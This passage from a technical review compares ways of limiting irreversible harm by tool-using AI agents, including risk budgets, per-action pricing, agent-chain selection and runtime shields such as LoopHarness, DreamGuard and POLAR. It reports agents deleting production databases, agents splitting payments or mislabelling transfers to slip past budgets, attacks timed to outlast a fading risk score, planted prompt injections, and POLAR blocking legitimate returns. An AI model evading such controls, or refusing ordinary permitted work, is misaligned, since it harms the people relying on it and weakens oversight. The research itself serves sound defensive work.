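Most of these objections favour a penalty for harm over a ceiling on its probability, provided that someone can set the right penalty. For many irreversible harms, nobody can, or the people affected disagree by a factor of a hundred. In the hundred tasks, a penalty of 500 units leads to a 2.6% chance of harm, one of 5,000 to 0.8%, and one of 50,000 to zero.

An error in the penalty assigned to each loss also does more damage as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the operator guesses that each loss does 2,000 units of harm and gives the agent 100,000 tasks in the usual proportions. The agent takes the 80,000 safest quick actions and destroys records about eight times. If the guess was right, the agent gained 80,000 units and did 16,000 units of harm. If each loss really does 20,000 units of harm, the total harm is 160,000 units, and the rule would not have stopped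 the agent. A 1% ceiling would have stopped it after about 100 of those actions, whatever the right penalty was.

The ceiling suits people who have to answer for what an agent does. A regulator can set it without knowing what the agent stands to gain, and an auditor can check it against the record of risks taken. A further reason, from Pozzi and colleagues, is that those who run a risk often bear only part of the harm, so the penalty they would choose to put on it is too low.

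After a loss, however, staying below the ceiling is a poor excuse for a risk that gained almost nothing. The owner of the records will ask why the agent didn't make a copy first. An operator can address this complaint by combining the ceiling with a penalty for risk, so that every risk has to be worth taking and the total stays limited. With a penalty of 2,000 units and a ceiling of 1%, the agent in the hundred tasks takes the 80 safest quick actions and leaves 0.2 percentage points of its budget unused.

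## Tests on language-model agents that use tools

In July 2026, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The title quotes the agent's admission, "The database is destroyed. It is my fault."

A check on that action could have prevented the loss if it had identified the database correctly. But checks on single actions can't limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. Since 2025, researchers have tested several systems that try to control the risk from groups or long sequences of actions. Two keep a running account of possible losses, and one chooses a combination of agents within a stated risk. Three others are shields, which check each proposed action against the agent's history, a risk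 score or a list of ways to undo it. None uses soft suppression, probably because operators can seldom adjust a commercial model's action probabilities.

### One account for a fleet of agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measure their irreversibility budget in money instead of probability. Nobody knows in advance how much of an order's cost will be lost after refunds and repairs, so their software charges the 95th percentile of that loss, the amount the loss will not exceed in 95% of cases. The software adds this charge to running totals for the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and blocks the order if any total would exceed its limit.

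In the simulation, each of the fifty purchasing agents may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars at a limited rate, and the company's loss limit is 250,000 dollars per trading day. After recovering what it can, the company loses an average of 25% of an order's value, and the 95th percentile of the loss is 52%. The agents normally propose about 25 orders a day in total. When news of a price rise arrives, they all try to buy at once, which adds about 125 proposals.

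When software checked each order separately, every order passed, but losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. Losses stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the shared account, losses never exceeded the limit. They averaged 48% of it because the software charged 52% of each order's value, while the average loss was only 25%.

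A simpler alternative is to stop all purchases once observed losses reach the limit. In the simulation, losses under this rule reached 103% of the limit when they were visible immediately, and 220% when they became visible 50 time steps late.

The shared account let through all the ordinary orders before the price rise but only 14% of those after it. Once the budget ran out, even routine purchases had to wait until the next day. Letting a human approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of the later purchases but added $75,000 of possible loss. Doubling the budget also let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the company's limit in 33% of runs. This is about what one would expect, since 48% of a doubled budget is close to the original limit.

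Charging half the correct price has almost the same effect as doubling the budget, and led to excessive losses in 32% of runs. Charging four times the correct price was safe but allowed only 5% of the proposed spending. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side, because operators can see blocked orders and correct the price, whereas prices that are too low cause no visible problem until the money is gone.

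Prices that are correct on ordinary days can fail when conditions change for all the agents at once. In one test, the event that triggered the purchases also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, so the average loss rose to 75% of an order's value while the software still charged 52%. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the account showed no problem. Raising the price helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a burst of 50, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps made the correction useless. False labels can also cause failures, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable.

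To find out how often agents take the same actions in practice, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler studied 38,452 public records from two benchmarks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material that agents read. Actions with outside effects, such as payments and deletions, made up 22% of tool calls. In τ-bench, which of these actions an agent took depended mostly on the task, as expected, since repeated attempts at one task tend to call for the same action. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence because a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of runs on average, even though the agents were working on different tasks. However, the records don't show whether the losses from such actions also rise together, which is what made the shared account fail in the simulation.

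Charging the 95th percentile of loss also works poorly for rare disasters. In the hundred tasks, no quick action has more than a 2% chance of destroying records, so the loss is zero in at least 98% of cases and its 95th percentile is zero. The software would therefore charge nothing and allow all 100 quick actions, with a 6.4% chance of irreversible harm. The simulation does not reveal this problem because nearly every order in it loses some money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a different risk measure might be better. Conditional value at risk, for example, averages the worst 5% of outcomes, so it would charge 40% of the possible loss for an action with a 2% risk.

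### Pricing each action like an insurer

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, prices actions by comparing them with a safe substitute. The operator fixes the substitutes in advance, so that nobody can choose one later to lower the price. Instead of sending an email, for example, the agent would save a draft, and instead of deleting a table it would record the proposed deletion. If L(a) is the eventual loss after action a, and L(a₀) the loss after its substitute, the price is

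$$c(a) = \max\big(0,\; \rho(L(a)) - \rho(L(a_0))\big), \qquad \rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big].$$

The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number, and a larger γ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose a deletion has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and its substitute is safe. The deletion's expected loss is only 10 units, but with γ = 0.005 its ρ is about 181 units higher than the substitute's.

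Before each action, the software sets aside a reserve, which is a cautious upper estimate of the action's cost, and subtracts it from the budget. If the budget can't cover the reserve, the agent has to use the substitute or ask a human. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, gives a guarantee for the losses themselves. Let $\ell_i$ be the extra loss from action i and $r_i$ its reserve. The conditions are

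$$\Pr(\ell_i > r_i \mid \text{history}) \le \alpha_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i \le \alpha.$$

By the union bound, the chance that any loss exceeds its reserve is then at most α. The reserves never add up to more than the budget, so the total loss stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − α.

This is a joint chance constraint on money lost. If 20 actions share an α of 5% equally, each loss can exceed its reserve only 0.25% of the time, so the reserves have to be large, and the software doesn't return the unused part. As in Wang's escrow for agent trees, each estimate must be right given everything that has happened so far. Chen left the direct test of this condition for later work, so the experiments don't establish that the 5% limit holds. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent's behaviour improves overall. An agent that can't afford one action may choose another whose harm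 the prices leave out, or refuse to do anything useful.

Pricing actions separately gives an agent a reason to split them up. In one of Chen's examples, amounts up to 50 dollars are free, so ten coupons of 50 dollars each cost nothing, while a single refund of 500 dollars has a price of 675. To remove this difference, Chen prices the cumulative amount E:

$$\Phi(E) = 1.5 \times \max(E - 50,\; 0).$$

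Each coupon then uses up budget equal to the increase in Φ it causes. The first uses none and the other nine use 75 each, so the total is 675, the same as for the refund. With a budget of 500, the agent could still issue seven coupons, although the refund would exceed the budget. The software therefore has to calculate the total for the whole set before allowing any part of it. It also has to recognise which actions belong together. This method can't prevent an agent from spreading one payment across several accounts if each account has its own budget.

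The largest experiment replayed 360 recorded runs in which three models worked on a database. With budgets of up to 6,250 units, no agent could delete a table. At 6,500 units, the budget allowed deletion, agents carried it out in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. The budget thus mainly determined whether agents could take this one action. In tests on refunds and customer-service records, results changed more gradually with the budget because the actions varied more in how many units they used. Releasing half of the authority agents requested, weighted by the type and size of each action, required a budget of 289 units for refunds and 6,457 for the database.

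Chen also had three models propose actions on a real database, in two staged tasks with five runs each. A budget of 500 units prevented all the losses that occurred without a budget. But the harmful actions were rated at well over 5,000 units, so that budget was certain to block them. A budget of 6,500 units was large enough to allow the deletion of an important table, so preventing it depended on the model. The two OpenAI models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two.

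### Choosing a chain of agents

Some jobs need a chain of agents, and an operator may have several to choose from at each stage. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The operator chooses a risk budget α, and the method looks for the chain with the lowest loss level ℓ such that

$$\Pr\big(\max_i R_i \le \ell\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

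where $R_i$ is the loss at stage i. A chance-constrained planner limits the probability of a given harm, whereas this method fixes the probability and makes the harm as small as possible. A loss might be how close a drone comes to an obstacle, or how much false information a language model adds to a report.

The method gives each stage i a share $\alpha_i$ of the budget α and finds the loss level that the stage exceeds with probability $\alpha_i$. By the union bound, the chance that any stage exceeds the highest of these levels is at most α. The algorithm divides the budget into small equal parts and works forwards through the stages. For each point in the network and each number of parts used so far, it keeps only the best chain it has found. This avoids testing every possible chain, since the number of chains can grow exponentially.

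If the losses at different stages are independent, the union bound leaves at most about half a percentage point of a 10% budget unused, given unlimited samples and very fine divisions. Shabadi and Alur tested the method on simulated navigation, manipulation and box-carrying tasks. The method found the same chains as an exhaustive search, and the risk levels of its loss estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the target. In one chain of eight agents with a 10% budget, the shares ranged from zero to 2.3%, so an equal division would have been poor.

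In a separate test with artificial losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 between stages but failed when losses were perfectly correlated. Agents that share a language model could easily make correlated mistakes. Shabadi and Alur tested only agents trained by reinforcement learning for control tasks, so their results don't show how strong that correlation would be. An error of two percentage points would also be too large for a 1% budget.

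### Risk that persists between tasks

Many language-model agents work in loops, in which they find a task, carry it out, save notes and start the next one. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that most safety software resets its record of suspicious events between tasks. If the software has an independent 5% chance of missing each attack, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 attacks succeeds.

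One remedy is to carry forward a risk score that fades over time, but an attacker can wait for it to fade. Suppose the score is 0.8 after a suspicious event, shrinks by 30% each round, and blocks sensitive actions while it is at least 0.5. It falls to 0.56 after one round and 0.39 after two, so the agent can then take sensitive actions again. This two-round wait doesn't depend on the length of the run.

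Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once a fixed rule detects certain violations, such as tampering with the agent's saved notes. In tests with a two-round wait, 97% of attacks succeeded when the score faded and none did when it stayed in place. But a false alarm, or a problem that someone has since fixed, can restrict the agent permanently. In a test of this, agents under LoopHarness never completed a full list of tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that an authorised person needs a way to reset the score.

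LoopHarness also limits the number of irreversible actions that break the operator's rules or accompany evidence of an attack. Let B be that limit, m the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, and δ the lowest chance that a second model detects an unauthorised action that the rules missed. Each detection stops the run. The expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is then at most

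$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta},$$

however long the run. If B is 3, m is 2 and δ is 50%, the bound is 8. This is a useful limit for small payments, but eight deletions could destroy eight archives. The value of δ is also an assumption, which the experiments don't measure.

In 1,000 simulated attacks on benchmark tasks, the attack success rate was 0.1% with LoopHarness and 88.4% to 97.6% with the alternatives. Agents using LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the corresponding attack-free tasks. Wu and colleagues designed the attacks to break the particular rules that LoopHarness enforces, so these figures are weak evidence about other attacks. In a separate test on tasks set aside in advance, 6.2% of attacks succeeded against ordinary safeguards in runs of 10 or 20 tasks, and none succeeded against LoopHarness.

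Unlike a risk budget, LoopHarness does not count approved actions towards its limit, because counting them would restrict an agent for doing legitimate work. An agent with permission to delete databases could therefore delete the wrong one and cause irreversible harm without using any of its limit.

### Pass, hold or block

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that can let an action pass, block it, or hold it for a cautious intervention when the risk is uncertain or has been building up. A small neural network summarises the run so far and predicts what the proposed action would do. It then gives one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is still developing. For example, copying a confidential file to a shared folder may look harmless until the agent creates a public link to the folder.

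The software smooths the second score in two ways, with a fading average and an average over recent steps. It combines the three resulting numbers, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, using weights $w_i$:

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1p_1)(1 - w_2p_2)(1 - w_3p_3).$$

DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate score exceeds one threshold, and holds it if S exceeds another.

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, they would record the highest combined score in each run and use the 95th lowest of these as the threshold for holding an action. About 5% of new safe runs would then trigger an alarm, provided they resemble the old ones. The procedure doesn't limit how many dangerous runs pass. If dangerous runs also receive low scores, most of them can pass even when the false-alarm rate is exactly on target.

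On held-out runs from the benchmark used for training, DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. In an online test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task performance. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, so an operator could run it before every action. However, an agent that searches for actions with low DreamGuard risk scores would tend to find actions that are riskier than their scores indicate.

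### Scoring whether an action can be undone

POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the agent could reverse an action, using a list that people write in advance for each tool. The score depends on the kind of recovery available, the list-writer's confidence in the entry (w, between 0 and 1), and the loss that would remain after recovery (d).

| Possible recovery | Score |
|---|---|
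| Exact inverse | w |
| Inverse that works only under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Partial compensation | w(1 − d) |
| None, because the action uses something up | 0 |
| None, because the effect is outside the system | 0 |

An action with partial compensation, a confidence of 0.95 and a remaining loss of 10% would score 0.855. If recovery takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score. It blocks any action that scores below 0.80 and can show which missing or costly recovery step caused the decision. It doesn't test the recovery by carrying it out.

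Kang and colleagues tested six models in three customer-service settings, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and setting. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations. The gains were clearest in the airline setting, where the rewards for four weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the retail setting, the reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, though many customers may have had good reasons to request them.

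Even the airline gains may have little to do with recovery plans. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that recognises only exact inverses blocks almost every change. For Qwen3-8B, that version improved the reward by 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080. Kang and colleagues also stress that reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

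### Probabilities, success rates and scores

The six approaches produce different kinds of evidence:

| Approach | Where tested | What the main results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared irreversibility budget | Simulation | How often losses exceed a limit |
| Insurance-style pricing | Simulation, recorded runs, staged database tasks | Reserves and losses |
| Choice of agent chain | Simulated control tasks | How often losses exceed a stated level |
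| LoopHarness | Benchmark tasks | How often planned attacks succeed |
| DreamGuard | Four benchmarks and an online test | Unsafe runs caught and false alarms |
| POLAR | Benchmark tasks | Task reward |

Only the shared budget and the choice of agent chain have estimates of the probability that losses exceed a stated level, and both sets of estimates come from simulations. For the shared budget, none of the 300 runs had an excessive loss, so the probability is at most 1.3% with 95% confidence if the simulated prices and conditions are right. Chen's theorem guarantees a probability, but the tests measured how much money the system reserved and how much the agents lost.

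The figures for LoopHarness and DreamGuard are conditional on an attack or an unsafe run. To turn them into a probability of harm, an operator would need to know how often such runs occur. If 1% of runs were unsafe and DreamGuard caught 77% of them, harm would occur in 0.23% of all runs, or in 2.3% if 10% were unsafe. The scores that DreamGuard and POLAR give to individual actions are not measured probabilities, so an operator can't add them up and compare the total with a risk budget. For example, a reversibility score of 0.80 doesn't mean a 20% chance of permanent loss.

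None of these tests measured a system in everyday use. The evidence from deployments consists largely of reports of individual accidents. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season. Such reports show that serious losses happen, but estimating how often they happen would also require counting the times agents did similar work without causing harm.
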